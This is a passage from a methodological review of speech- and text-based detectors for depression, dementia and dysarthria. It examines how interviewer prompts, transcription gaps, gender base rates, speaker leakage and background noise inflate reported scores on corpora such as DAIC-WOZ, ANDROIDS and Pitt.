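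The graph network again shows which words it associates with depression. In the English interviews, it relies mainly on three of Ellie's prompts, which ask how the participant copes, whether they still go to therapy, and whether they find therapy useful. It relies little on her questions about PTSD and symptoms. The two therapy prompts are the kind of follow-up that revealed which participants were depressed in the 2024 experiment. In ANDROIDS, the network relies on questions about family, the past week and work, which are harder to explain in that way.

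### The test split

| Model | Input | Development split | Test split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Longformer | Ellie | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Graph network | Participant | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Graph network | Ellie | 0.88 | 0.62 |

These are macro F1 scores on DAIC-WOZ. On the 47 test interviews, the participant-only Longformer keeps nearly all of its score, while the interviewer-only one drops almost to the 0.48 expected from tossing a coin. Both graph networks lose 0.26. The interviewer-only graph network is still 0.03 ahead of the participant-only one, but its test score is well below the result that had looked like a record.

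The class scores again let us calculate the number of errors. The participant-only graph network made 19, missing 2 of the 14 depressed participants and raising 17 false alarms. The interviewer-only version made 17, with 4 missed and 13 false alarms. A program that labeled nobody as depressed would have made only 14 errors, though its macro F1 would be 0.41. Even here, Ellie's prompts seem to contain some information about the label. The interviewer-only network flagged 23 of the 47 people, including 10 of the depressed participants. Flagging 23 people at random would find at least that many depressed participants only about 4% of the time.

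Watawana and colleagues suggest that the Longformer resists the shortcut better because it models meaning, not just keywords. This is a strange reading of the 0.53, because the interviewer-only Longformer was trained only on prompts and could not have used participants' answers instead. Its low score suggests that what it learned from the training interviews did not carry over to new ones. Training a Longformer on both speakers' words might show whether it relies more on answers than on prompts.

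The fall in scores more likely comes from how the team chose its settings. The graph network's development scores are the same as in 2024, when Burdisso and colleagues picked the best of 100 trials on the same 35 interviews, and the 2026 paper again reports the best of several set-ups. If the network had not been selected for its development score and had the same true error rate on both splits, a drop this large would occur only 1% or 2% of the time.

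How much of the drop selection explains depends on the models' long-run error rate. If 100 unrelated models each had a rate of 30%, the chance that at least one would make five errors or fewer on 35 people, as both graph networks did, is 93%. At a rate of 40%, the chance falls to 9%. The networks misclassified 36% and 40% of the test participants, so selection alone may not explain the whole drop. Bad luck on the test split could explain the rest, since 47 people is also a small sample. The test interviews may also differ in some way from the others.

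Ishikawa and Duke measured the same problem directly on E-DAIC. They built 96 models from different combinations of inputs, ways of averaging and learning methods. They ranked the models by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the test split, and again on the 56 test participants. The 219 people were more than six times as many as in the DAIC-WOZ development split. Even so, the best model in cross-validation came 20th on the test split, the best on the test split had come 41st in cross-validation, and no model was in the top three of both rankings. When they drew new samples from the test participants 4,000 times, the model that had ranked first on the test split came first in only 32% of them.

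On E-DAIC's test split, Watawana and colleagues report that the interviewer-only versions of both designs did at least as well overall as the participant-only ones. For the depressed class, however, the graph network's F1 fell from 0.54 on the development split to 0.47 on the test split with participants' words, and from 0.57 to 0.33 with Ellie's. Neither test score is good, since at least 17 of the 56 test participants are depressed and a program that flagged everybody would get 0.47 or more. The steeper fall for Ellie's words would be expected if the useful cue had come from human operators, who are absent from the test split. Selection on the development split could produce the same pattern, and the published scores aren't enough to tell the two causes apart.

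### Interviewer text made from gaps

The near-perfect scores on ANDROIDS need a different explanation from those on DAIC-WOZ. According to Tao and colleagues, all speakers answered the same questions, so the questions should not separate patients from controls. Either the interviewers behaved differently with the two groups, or the text that Watawana and colleagues labelled as interviewer speech contains something else.

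The second possibility is a serious one because of how the team produced this text. ANDROIDS has no transcripts, and its timing files give start and end times only for the participant's turns. E-DAIC's transcripts cover only the participant. For both corpora, the team therefore treated all the audio between participant turns as the interviewer's, extracted it, and transcribed it with WhisperX, a speech-recognition program. A gap may contain a question, but it may also contain a pause, a cough or room noise.

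The average lengths that Tao and colleagues published show how much of this material there is in each group:

| Average per person, in seconds | Depressed | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Whole interview | 198.8 | 268.0 |
| Participant's turns | 176.4 | 207.9 |
| Everything else | 22.4 | 60.1 |

The last row is calculated by subtraction. The stretches that became "interviewer" text are nearly three times as long for controls as for patients. For the length of whole interviews, the averages and standard deviations that Tao and colleagues report give a t statistic of about 5, and 2 is usually enough for statistical significance. Their statement that this difference is not significant must be a mistake.

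Depression probably didn't cause this difference directly. Depressed people tend to take longer to respond, which would make the gaps longer for patients, not shorter. A more natural explanation is that the two groups' interviews were conducted differently. Perhaps the interviewers chatted more with healthy volunteers, different people interviewed the two groups, or the recordings started and stopped at different points. Tao and colleagues matched the groups on age, gender and education, but they don't report whether the same interviewers saw both groups or whether each center recorded both. Whatever the reason, longer gaps usually produce more text, and a model might separate the groups quite well from the amount of text alone.

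Speech recognizers can also invent words when nobody is speaking. In an E-DAIC excerpt from Watawana and colleagues, the interviewer's side includes "Thanks for watching!" during a conversation about coping with emotions. People say this at the end of online videos, but Ellie would have no reason to say it. In an ANDROIDS excerpt, the interviewer says "Grazie" ("thank you") while the participant is describing her family, which is odd because the interviewer had instructions to keep quiet. If the recognizer tends to fill silences with particular phrases, those phrases will be more common where silences are longer or more numerous, and a classifier could use them as a measure of silence.

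Speaker separation also fails in the other direction. In another E-DAIC excerpt, "why did you stop" is attributed to the participant, right after the participant says they no longer go to therapy. This is almost certainly Ellie's follow-up question. The participant-only models for E-DAIC may therefore have been trained on some of her prompts, which would make the two versions look more alike than they should.

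Watawana and colleagues acknowledge that transcription errors and poor speaker separation may have affected the comparison. They report a 15.3% word error rate for the recognizer on the participant's side of E-DAIC, measured against the corpus's own transcripts. But according to Ringeval and colleagues, Google's speech-recognition service produced those transcripts, so the figure is the rate at which two programs disagree. There is no error rate for the interviewer's side, where the invented text would be.

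That silence and transcription explain the ANDROIDS result is only a hypothesis. Nobody seems to have tested it, and the interviewers may really have asked patients and controls different things. Several fairly cheap experiments could settle the matter:

- Train a classifier on the number and length of the gaps in ANDROIDS, without any words. If it comes close to 0.98, the wording of the questions is unnecessary.
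- Have a person transcribe the gaps. In total they last only about 76 minutes. If an interviewer-only model trained on the human transcripts still scores near 0.98, the recognizer is not to blame.
- Run the recognizer on only the parts of the gaps where no one speaks, and train a model on whatever text comes out. It should do no better than chance.
- Compare two transcripts of the same interviews. The 189 sessions that E-DAIC shares with DAIC-WOZ already have human transcripts of both speakers, so a team could train one interviewer-only model on those and another on the WhisperX text.

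The first and third experiments would also pick up differences between recording sessions, such as a recorder left running longer for one group. The DAIC-WOZ results don't have this problem, because they are based on human transcripts of what Ellie said.

New corpora can avoid the problem by recording each speaker separately. *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis* (2026) uses 107 German sessions in which patient and interviewer talked over video from different rooms, so each speaker has a separate audio file. All the patients had major depression, so these sessions can't be used to distinguish depressed people from healthy ones, but the same setup would work in a study with controls.

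### Other groups and newer models

No independent group seems to have repeated the interviewer-only experiment on any of the three corpora. The closest thing to outside support is still the 2016 contest entry by Williamson and colleagues.

Ishikawa and Duke's audit is independent, but it addresses the broader question of whether high scores on one corpus carry over to others. They reproduced Daly and Olukoya's published program, which combines audio and text and reaches a macro F1 of 0.955 on ANDROIDS. It scored 0.238 on E-DAIC without retraining, the same as a program that calls all 275 people depressed. Its AUC was 0.52, so a better cut-off would not have fixed the problem. Its text component was built for Italian, which makes failure on English interviews unsurprising. The audio component did better on a Chinese corpus, CMDC, with an AUC of 0.77. The audit can't show what the program learned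 from ANDROIDS, but most of it was of little use on other corpora.

The audit also gives a more cautious estimate of how well a model can classify participants from their own words. Ishikawa and Duke trained a model on 274 of the 275 E-DAIC participants, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every participant. With the participants' text, macro F1 was 0.62. Adding a score from a large language model given the whole conversation, including Ellie's side, raised it to 0.72.

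They were aware of the problem with prompts and argue that their design avoids it. The language model was not trained on E-DAIC labels, and it passes on only a single probability, so the trained classifier never receives the wording or order of Ellie's questions. This rules out a shortcut learned from the labels, but the language model could still use the prompts, since a general-purpose model can infer a diagnosis from Ellie's follow-ups without any labels. The probability alone ranked participants much better than the text classifier did, with an AUC of 0.83 against 0.65. The prompts could explain that gap, but a stronger model may also simply understand the answers better. Running the language model again without Ellie's lines would show how much its performance depends on them.

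Other recent detectors also include the interviewer. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* uses the timing between the two speakers as a separate input alongside audio and text. Slow replies are a plausible sign of depression, so timing may be legitimate evidence, but on DAIC-WOZ it also depends on the operator. The paper again tunes the weights for combining the three inputs, and the cut-off for calling someone depressed, on the development split, which has 33 people after exclusions.

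Zhang and Poellabauer (2025), in *Mitigating Interviewer Bias in Multimodal Depression Detection*, try to remove the bias while keeping the whole conversation. They criticize models that rely on hand-picked questions about mental health, because such models may fail in less structured interviews. They instead train a transformer on the full dialogue and use adversarial learning to counter the bias. In methods of this kind, a second network is trained to recover an unwanted cue from the main model's internal representation, and the main model is trained to prevent this while still predicting the label. This approach is attractive when answers make no sense without their questions. However, an answer can contain the same cue, since "I stopped going to therapy" reveals as much as the question that prompted it. A model that has to discard every trace of Ellie's choices may also lose some of what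 the participant said.

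## Gender and speaker identity in the DAIC-WOZ recordings

Removing Ellie's speech from a recording still leaves the participant's voice, which usually reveals their gender and often their identity. A model can use either to predict the label without detecting any sign of depression.

### What gender alone predicts

Bailey and Plumbley counted the depressed women and men in the training and development splits. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, give the corresponding counts for the test split. The last column of the table shows the macro F1 of a classifier that labels every woman as depressed and every man as not depressed.

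| Part | Depressed women | Depressed men | Macro F1 from gender alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training split | 17 of 44 (39%) | 14 of 63 (22%) | 0.58 |
| Development split | 7 of 19 (37%) | 5 of 16 (31%) | 0.51 |
| Test split | 7 of 24 (29%) | 7 of 23 (30%) | 0.47 |

Tossing a coin would score 0.48 or 0.49 on each split. Predicting from gender therefore scores about 0.10 better than a coin toss on the training split and almost no better on the other two.

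Even in the training split, the gender rule is right for only 62% of people, while calling nobody depressed is right for 71%. But many teams train on equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed participants, which makes gender more predictive. If a team keeps all 31 depressed participants and randomly draws 31 non-depressed ones, it will draw about 11 women and 20 men. About 61% of the women in the training data are then depressed, compared with 41% of the men, so guessing "depressed" for every woman is right more often than not.

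### Balancing the training data

Bailey and Plumbley tested whether audio models use this cue. They rebuilt DepAudioNet, a neural network from the 2016 contest that takes mel-spectrograms as input. A mel-spectrogram is a grid of numbers showing a sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching the resolution of human hearing. They suspected that this format emphasizes pitch and vocal tract resonances, which both differ between men and women. For comparison, they built a similar network that takes the raw sound wave and learns its own filters.

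They first trained each network in the usual way, with equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed participants. They then trained it again on 14 recordings from each of the four combinations of gender and label, because the smallest group, depressed men, had only 14. The two scores in each cell come from versions that differ only in how quickly the learning rate decreases.

| Network | Macro F1, usual training | Macro F1, balanced by gender |
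|---|---|---|
| DepAudioNet (mel-spectrogram) | 0.627, 0.634 | 0.539, 0.549 |
| Raw audio, one filter layer | 0.604, 0.619 | 0.609, 0.641 |
| Raw audio, two filter layers | 0.648, 0.658 | 0.617, 0.630 |

Bailey and Plumbley concluded that gender bias can inflate scores on DAIC-WOZ and that raw audio may be less prone to it. They acknowledge testing only one dataset and one type of architecture. The scores also come from just 35 development interviews, so a drop of 0.09 amounts to two or three people. Balancing also reduced the training set from 62 recordings to 56, which alone could lower the score slightly.

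A bigger problem is that gender hardly predicts depression in the development split. A model that stopped using gender should lose very little there, so at least part of the 0.09 drop needs another explanation. Training on several random sets of 56 recordings with the original gender mix would show how much of the drop is due to chance and having less training data.

The separate scores for women and men are better evidence that the networks used gender. After balancing, F1 for depressed women fell in all six comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.22, and F1 for depressed men rose in five. This would happen if the networks had previously overpredicted depression in women and underpredicted it in men. The raw-audio networks show the same pattern, and in one of them F1 fell from 0.615 to 0.462 for depressed women and rose from 0.267 to 0.598 for depressed men. Their overall scores changed little because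 the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so using raw audio may do little to prevent this bias. All of these figures are imprecise because they are based on only seven depressed women and five depressed men.

### Base rates and individual speakers

Gender is linked to depression outside the dataset too, unlike a recording artifact such as fan noise in one room. Hu and colleagues report that depression is about twice as common among women as among men. A model that relies on this difference might therefore seem to be using sound medical knowledge.

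Bayes' rule separates what gender contributes from what the voice contributes:

odds(depressed | voice, gender) = odds(depressed | gender) × P(voice | depressed, gender) / P(voice | not depressed, gender)

The first factor on the right is the base rate expressed as odds, which in the training split is 17/27 = 0.63 for women and 14/49 = 0.29 for men. The remaining fraction is the evidence from the individual's voice. Suppose a woman and a man both speak in a way that is twice as common among depressed people of their gender as among those who are not depressed. The woman's probability of depression is 0.56 and the man's is 0.36. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model flags her and not him, although their voices provide equally strong evidence.

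Treating women and men differently would be correct in a clinic where the base rates matched those in the training data. But these rates depend on who volunteered for the study, and they don't hold even in the corpus's own test split. A model that used only gender also couldn't distinguish one woman from another or one man from another, so its AUC would be 0.5 within each gender, however well it did on the two groups together.

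As with Ellie's questions, whether gender is a shortcut depends on what the developers claim. If they claim that the model detects depression from the voice, it should not rely on the base rate of depression for each gender, even when that rate is accurate. If they want the best estimate of a patient's risk, they can reasonably include the base rate, preferably as a separate number that each clinic can set for its own patients. It is also legitimate to use gender when interpreting the voice, since a pitch that is unusually low for a woman may be ordinary for a man.

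### Subtracting the contribution of gender

Hu and colleagues tried to remove the base rate and keep the rest. Their method trains two networks together, one that receives only the speaker's gender and one that receives both gender and voice. For each possible label, the final score is

score = log σ(G + F) − log σ(G + F₀),

where G is the output of the gender-only network, F is the output of the other network, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. F₀ is a constant, learned in training, that replaces F when there is no input. The first term is the ordinary prediction, and the second is what the model would predict from gender alone. The method is "counterfactual" because the second term describes a situation that didn't occur, in which the model knew the speaker's gender but had heard nothing.

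The subtraction does not completely remove F's dependence on gender. The function log σ flattens out as its input grows, so the same voice evidence adds less to a score that gender has already raised.

The test split suits this experiment because depression is equally common among its women and men. A model gains nothing there by using gender, so any large difference in how often it flags the two groups is suspicious. Hu and colleagues trained two audio models, named STA and NetVLAD after their main components, on the other 142 interviews. They compared their correction method with Bailey and Plumbley's, which cuts all four groups to the same size, and with no correction at all. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy, recall and flagging ratios they report.

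| Model | Correction | Women flagged, of 24 | Men flagged, of 23 | Correct, of 47 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA | None | 11 | 4 | 32 | 0.626 |
| STA | Equal groups | 7 | 7 | 31 | 0.593 |
| STA | Counterfactual | 6 | 8 | 33 | 0.644 |
| NetVLAD | None | 10 | 5 | 38 | 0.776 |
| NetVLAD | Equal groups | 7 | 8 | 36 | 0.726 |
| NetVLAD | Counterfactual | 7 | 9 | 39 | 0.804 |

The uncorrected models flag women much more often than men. If STA's 15 flags were unrelated to gender, at least 11 would fall on women only about 4% of the time. This is clearer evidence of a gender shortcut than the overall scores from the balancing experiment.

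The counterfactual method improves accuracy by one person for each model, too little to show that it detects depression better. It has a larger effect on who gets flagged, but it overcorrects slightly, so both models flag more men than women. Training on equal groups comes closest to flagging men and women equally, but gives one or two fewer correct answers. Because gender can't help on this split, that loss probably comes from training on 76 interviews instead of 142. Some of the drop that Bailey and Plumbley saw may have the same cause, though they discarded far less data.

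Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection*, instead used adversarial learning on E-DAIC to remove the speaker's gender as a cue. They report that macro F1 rose by up to 13 points, from 0.55 to 0.68. This gain is hard to accept as a correction for gender bias. For the model that gained most, they give an F1 for depression of 0.58 overall, but 0.34 for men and 0.49 for women. This is impossible, because the overall figure must lie between the other two. Also, 74% of the women's test segments are labelled "depressed", against 19% of the men's. Calling every woman depressed and every man not depressed would score 0.73 on those segments, higher than any of their models. Removing gender should have lowered the scores on such a test set, so any real improvement must have come from something else, such as less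 overfitting.

### Recognizing the speaker instead of the illness

Each DAIC-WOZ participant has one interview and one label, so a model trained on someone's speech can later get their label right by recognizing the speaker. The official split prevents this by assigning each participant to only one subset. But audio models usually work on short segments, and some teams split the recordings into segments and then divide these randomly between training and test data. This puts segments of the same interview in both sets, a fault known as speaker leakage.

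Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how having the same speakers in the training and test sets affects accuracy on DAIC-WOZ. They set aside 38 participants and used half of each person's segments, 714 in all, as the test set. They then compared two training sets of 5,117 segments each. One came entirely from the other 151 participants, while the other included the remaining 714 segments from the 38 test participants. A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a network already trained on large amounts of speech, classified 97.65% of the test segments correctly when its training set included the test speakers and 58.74% when it did not. The second figure is barely better than the 54.76% scored by another of their models, which apparently gave every segment the same label.

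With leakage, the network's learned representations could also be used to identify the speaker, out of 38 people, with 91% accuracy. Yeh and colleagues attribute the high scores to voice identity, but segments from one interview also share a microphone position, a noise level and a topic. With only one session per person, the experiment can't separate the effect of voice from the effects of these other features.

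Leakage has a similar effect on other models and in another language. In *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on features from a pretrained speech network. Splitting the data by segment instead of by speaker raised F1 for the depressed class from 0.481 to 0.747 on E-DAIC, and from 0.628 to 0.856 on MODMA, a Mandarin corpus.

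Leakage can also make the model worse. When Danylenko and Unold trained an audio model to predict PHQ-8 scores, leakage reduced its average error on the validation data from 4.98 points to 3.60. But its error on new speakers rose from 5.00 to 5.37, which is worse than the 5.15 from always guessing the training average. The leaked data rewarded the model for memorizing speakers, which didn't help with new ones.

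It isn't clear how many published results have this fault. Danylenko and Unold found it in 6 of the 66 DAIC-WOZ studies they reviewed and could not rule it out in another 16. In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues (2026) judged that 12 of 25 studies on detecting depression from audio leaked data or were at high risk of it, but their criteria are loose. They count one study because it focuses on identifying speakers, which is not leakage if the test speakers are new, and two others because their training and validation curves look suspiciously alike.

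### Removing the speaker's identity

Keeping training and test speakers separate makes the test fair, but a network can still memorize its 107 training voices instead of learning what depression sounds like. In *Enhancing accuracy and privacy in speech-based depression detection through speaker disentanglement*, Ravi, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this, partly to protect patients' privacy. As a preliminary check, they used voice-conversion software to give every DAIC-WOZ participant the same voice. DepAudioNet's macro F1 rose slightly, from 0.608 to 0.624.

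Their main experiments removed identity during training. In the adversarial version, the network minimizes

L = L_depression − λ L_speaker,

where each L measures how wrong one kind of prediction is and λ sets the balance between them. The minus sign rewards the network for being bad at identifying speakers. Pushing it to be as wrong as possible can make training unstable, so Ravi and colleagues also designed three versions that push it towards giving every training speaker the same probability.

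They tested the four methods on nine combinations of audio features and network. Depression detection on the development split improved in all 36 cases, 22 of them significantly. The best macro F1 was 0.80, a record for audio alone. But that score came from a majority vote among five copies of the network, which had reached 0.69 without the method. When the team averaged the copies' outputs instead, the method raised the score only from 0.579 to 0.580.

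On the test split, 30 of the 36 scores were higher with the method than without it, but the best was 0.55, not far above the 0.48 from tossing a coin. In their text, Ravi and colleagues attribute this score to the network that had reached 0.80, but their results table lists 0.46 for that network, below the 0.52 it scored without identity removal.

Other teams' results are also mixed. In *Non-uniform Speaker Disentanglement For Depression Detection From Raw Speech Signals*, Wang, Ravi and Alwan (2023) applied more adversarial pressure to a network's early layers and reported an F1 of 0.73 on DAIC-WOZ, while speaker identification fell by 50%. Yeh and colleagues added an adversarial speaker classifier to six models, and accuracy on new speakers rose in three and fell in three. The method also didn't make leaked data safe to use. In their fine-tuned wav2vec model, it cut speaker identification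 from 91% to 67%, but accuracy on the leaked test was still 95%.

Removing information about speaker identity may also remove evidence of depression. Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023), in *Manifestation of depression in speech*, argue that depression affects some of the same vocal characteristics that identify a speaker. A slow, flat voice could be a symptom or just how someone has always talked, and one interview per person can't show which. Recordings of the same people while depressed and after recovery would help distinguish the two, because the speaker would stay the same while the label changed.

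## Dementia, dysarthria and Parkinson's corpora: diagnosis from recordings without speech

Disguising a speaker's voice does not remove the sound of the room or the microphone. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) says it is rather common for medical datasets to record patients and controls in different rooms or conditions, and recommends the **non-speech test** to check for this problem. Researchers delete the speech from every recording, train a classifier on what is left, and see whether it can still predict the diagnosis of new people. They find the non-speech segments from transcript timestamps or with a voice activity detector, a program that estimates when someone is speaking. Gauder, Riera and colleagues (2026) released software that runs the test, described in *A Toolkit for Detecting Spurious Correlations in Speech Datasets*.

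### The Pitt corpus and its versions

The most widely used English dataset for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech is the Pitt corpus, which dates from 1983 to 1988, according to *Dementia classification from spontaneous speech using wrapper-based feature selection* (2025). Patients and healthy older people described the "Cookie Theft" picture, a drawing from a standard language examination. Several versions of these recordings now circulate. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, compare them:

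| Version | Patients' recordings | Controls' recordings | Noise already removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Pitt | 309 | 243 | No |
| Denoised Pitt | 309 | 243 | Yes |
| ADReSS (2020 contest) | 78 | 78 | Yes |
| ADReSSo (2021 contest) | 122 | 115 | Yes |
| ADReSS-M (2023 contest) | 122 | 115 | No |

In ADReSS and ADReSSo, patients and controls are matched for age and gender. Nobody has published the noise-removal methods used for the cleaned versions, and many papers don't report whether they used the original or the denoised Pitt recordings.

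### Alzheimer's disease from silence

The choice of version matters a great deal. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) noticed that one earlier team had reported 94% accuracy on the original recordings, while audio-only models on the contest data reached 73% to 79%. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on different parts of the original recordings, using one recording per participant and at most 35 seconds of audio. They did the same with the contest data and with a Mandarin corpus in which people describe the same picture.

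| Corpus | Full recording | Participant's speech | Non-speech segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Pitt | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | – | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | – | 61.3% |

An accuracy of 98.9% on the silences in the original Pitt recordings corresponds to about three errors among 260 people. Always answering "Alzheimer's" would be right for about 63%, since 168 of the 267 available participants were patients. Classification from the full recordings made about seven errors among 255 people, so the silences were at least as informative as the full recordings.

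Scores on the comparison corpora are much closer to chance, as one would hope. The Mandarin score is slightly below 59%, the share of healthy people in that corpus, although the silence test there covered only 65 speakers. On ADReSS, random guessing would do at least as well as the classifier about 6% of the time. The ADReSSo result is less reassuring, because guessing would reach its score of 61.3% on 235 people less than 1% of the time.

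Silence can contain legitimate evidence of dementia, because people with dementia may pause for longer while they search for a word. To remove this cue, Liu and colleagues joined all the silences in a recording end to end. For example, ten four-second pauses and forty one-second pauses would both become 40 seconds of continuous background. The classifier receives the first 35 seconds, with nothing to mark where one pause ended and the next began.

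This doesn't remove every trace of pause length. Each join can leave a small jump in the sound, and short pauses leave more joins than long ones. *Beyond Decodability* (Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues, 2026) processed each segment separately for this reason. The average recording also lasts only 70 seconds, so some people's silences probably added up to less than 35 seconds. For those people, the length of the clip would still reflect total pause time. But the same traces would be present in the Mandarin corpus, where the classifier detected nothing.

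In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the network on participants' speech alone and then had it classify the interviewers' speech, counting an answer as correct if it matched the participant's diagnosis. It was right for 83.1% of the Pitt clips and 64.1% of the Mandarin ones. In DAIC-WOZ transcripts, the interviewer's choice of questions reveals the label, but this network had learned only from participants' voices. It may have relied on properties of the recording, which both voices in a session share. The 83.1% may be too high, because Liu and colleagues don't say whether they tested interviewers from the same sessions that supplied the training speech. If they did, the network could have recognized individual sessions, much as depression models recognize speakers who appear in both the training and test data.

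The effect also appears without a large neural network. Simpler classifiers given 6,373 standard acoustic measurements of the silences reached 80% to 88% on Pitt and 49% to 56% on the Mandarin corpus.

### What differs between the Pitt recordings?

Liu and colleagues blame background noise and other features of the recording environment, without identifying a particular source. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) points to a possible source in the ADReSSo training data. The original MP3 files of 16 of the 77 controls have a constant bit rate, meaning every second of sound takes up the same amount of data, while those of the other controls and all 81 patients have a variable bit rate. The two kinds of file have different levels of background noise, most reliably between 14 and 16 kHz.

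This can't be the main cause. A rule that called those 16 people healthy and everyone else ill would be right for 97 of 158 people, or 61%. The classifiers also used audio resampled to 16,000 values per second, which preserves only frequencies below 8 kHz, so they could have used the difference only if it extends well below the band where it is clearest.

The same paper also makes the near-perfect Pitt score harder to explain. Its classifiers reached an average AUC of up to 0.66 on ADReSSo's non-speech segments, but performed close to chance on the original, unprocessed versions of those recordings. These recordings also come from Pitt, so a classifier should have done very well on them if the diagnosis can almost always be predicted from the silences in Pitt. The study's design may explain the discrepancy. The team used features from a network it did not fine-tune and rescaled them, apparently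 for each recording separately, which would remove much of a steady background hum.

Sun and colleagues' main model, which also kept its speech network fixed, similarly scored about the same on the original Pitt recordings as on the denoised version, whereas Liu and colleagues' full-recording accuracy fell from 97% to 82% after noise removal. Training on the original recordings also gave the best results on the Lu corpus, an independent collection of 56 descriptions of the same picture, where a model that had learned only Pitt's background noise should have failed. Consistent with this, *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2020), which introduced ADReSS, cites accuracies of just 62% and 64% for earlier models that used only acoustic features of Pitt recordings.

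None of these studies repeated Liu and colleagues' experiment exactly. The original files probably do contain a strong artifact, since two very different kinds of classifier detected it, but many models don't seem to rely on it. The artifact may come from differences in rooms or equipment when the recordings were made in the 1980s, or from their later conversion to MP3. Running the non-speech test separately on files with each bit-rate mode would be an easy first step towards finding out which.

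### UA-Speech and TORGO

Dysarthria is a speech disorder in which damage to the brain or nerves weakens control of the muscles used for speaking. Researchers created two English corpora, UA-Speech and TORGO, to improve speech recognition for people with the condition, and varied recording conditions help with that. Other teams later used the corpora to train dysarthria detectors. For that use, it is a serious fault if recording conditions differ between patients and controls.

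UA-Speech has 15 speakers with cerebral palsy and 13 controls. TORGO has 8 speakers with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and 7 controls, according to *SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark that includes TORGO. *On Using the UA-Speech and TORGO Databases* (Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi, 2022) lists seven TORGO speakers in each group, but its accuracies are consistent with a total of 15 speakers. For example, 93.3% is 14 out of 15.

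Schu and colleagues began by estimating each recording's signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise),

where P is average power. The unit is the decibel (dB). At 0 dB speech and noise are equally powerful, and each additional 10 dB makes the speech ten times stronger relative to the noise. In UA-Speech the average was 3.7 dB for controls and −7.6 dB for patients, and in TORGO it was 2.1 dB and −4.0 dB. The values vary widely within each group, and other estimators give different absolute values, but all of them show a considerable gap. Some of it could come from the patients themselves, because a weak voice lowers the ratio even in an identical room.

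The team then trained seven classifiers on speech alone and on non-speech segments alone. They tested on each speaker in turn, after training on all the others. Five of the seven are shown here, with the percentage of speakers classified correctly:

| Classifier | UA-Speech, speech | UA-Speech, non-speech | TORGO, speech | TORGO, non-speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on a compact description of the spectrum | 81.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 88.9 |
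| Convolutional network on mel-spectrograms | 95.2 | 97.6 | 53.3 | 77.8 |
| Auto-encoder network on mel-spectrograms | 98.8 | 100.0 | 71.1 | 100.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 95.2 | 97.6 | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 54.8 | 58.3 | 55.6 | 57.8 |

Labelling every speaker dysarthric would score about 54% on UA-Speech and 53% on TORGO. Most of the classifiers score far higher using only the non-speech parts of the recordings, and several score higher on those parts than on the speech. That advantage may come partly from having more audio, since the average UA-Speech speaker contributes 1,323 seconds of non-speech and only 564 of speech. But the extra non-speech audio could help only if it carried information about the speaker's group.

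For the last row, Schu and colleagues kept the speech network fixed and trained only a small classifier on its output. They suggest that such a network is less sensitive to noise because it has learned from large amounts of noisy speech. But this classifier is also near chance on speech, so it may have learned nothing. A later experiment supports that reading. In *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, Amiri and Kodrasi (2024) trained a classifier of the same size on the output of a fixed wav2vec 2.0, and the classifier easily picked up differences in background noise. Their learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, was more than 300 times higher than the one Schu and colleagues used, so the classifier in the table may have needed more training.

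### Five more corpora

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) examined how widespread the problem is by comparing models trained on the first second of each recording, on the full recording and on its non-speech segments, before and after noise removal. They used five corpora: E-DAIC, TORGO, two Parkinson's corpora (NeuroVoz, in Spanish, and MDVR-KCL, in English) and UCLASS, a collection of recordings of people who stutter. UCLASS has no healthy controls, so the model trained on it had to predict the recording location instead.

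They used three sets of acoustic features, trained on about 80% of the speakers, and tested on the remaining 20%. The table shows the range of weighted F1 across the three sets.

| Corpus | Test speakers | First second | Full recording | Non-speech | Non-speech, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 3 | 0.75–0.87 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.71–0.74 |
| E-DAIC | 55 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.60–0.72 |
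| NeuroVoz | 22 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.48–0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | 7 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.54–0.87 |
| UCLASS (recording site) | 26 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.68–0.85 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.61–0.66 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that non-speech cues may substantially influence performance in several of these corpora. They note that they have not identified the cues or shown that all of the performance comes from them. The results are also weaker than they look because they come from a single split of each corpus, with no measure of uncertainty.

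The depression result is the least convincing. In the labels Jouaiti and Ma describe, 209 of the 275 E-DAIC participants are not depressed. Always answering "not depressed" would therefore give a weighted F1 of about 0.66. Several of the scores are no higher, and the best, 0.75, exceeds it by the equivalent of about five people.

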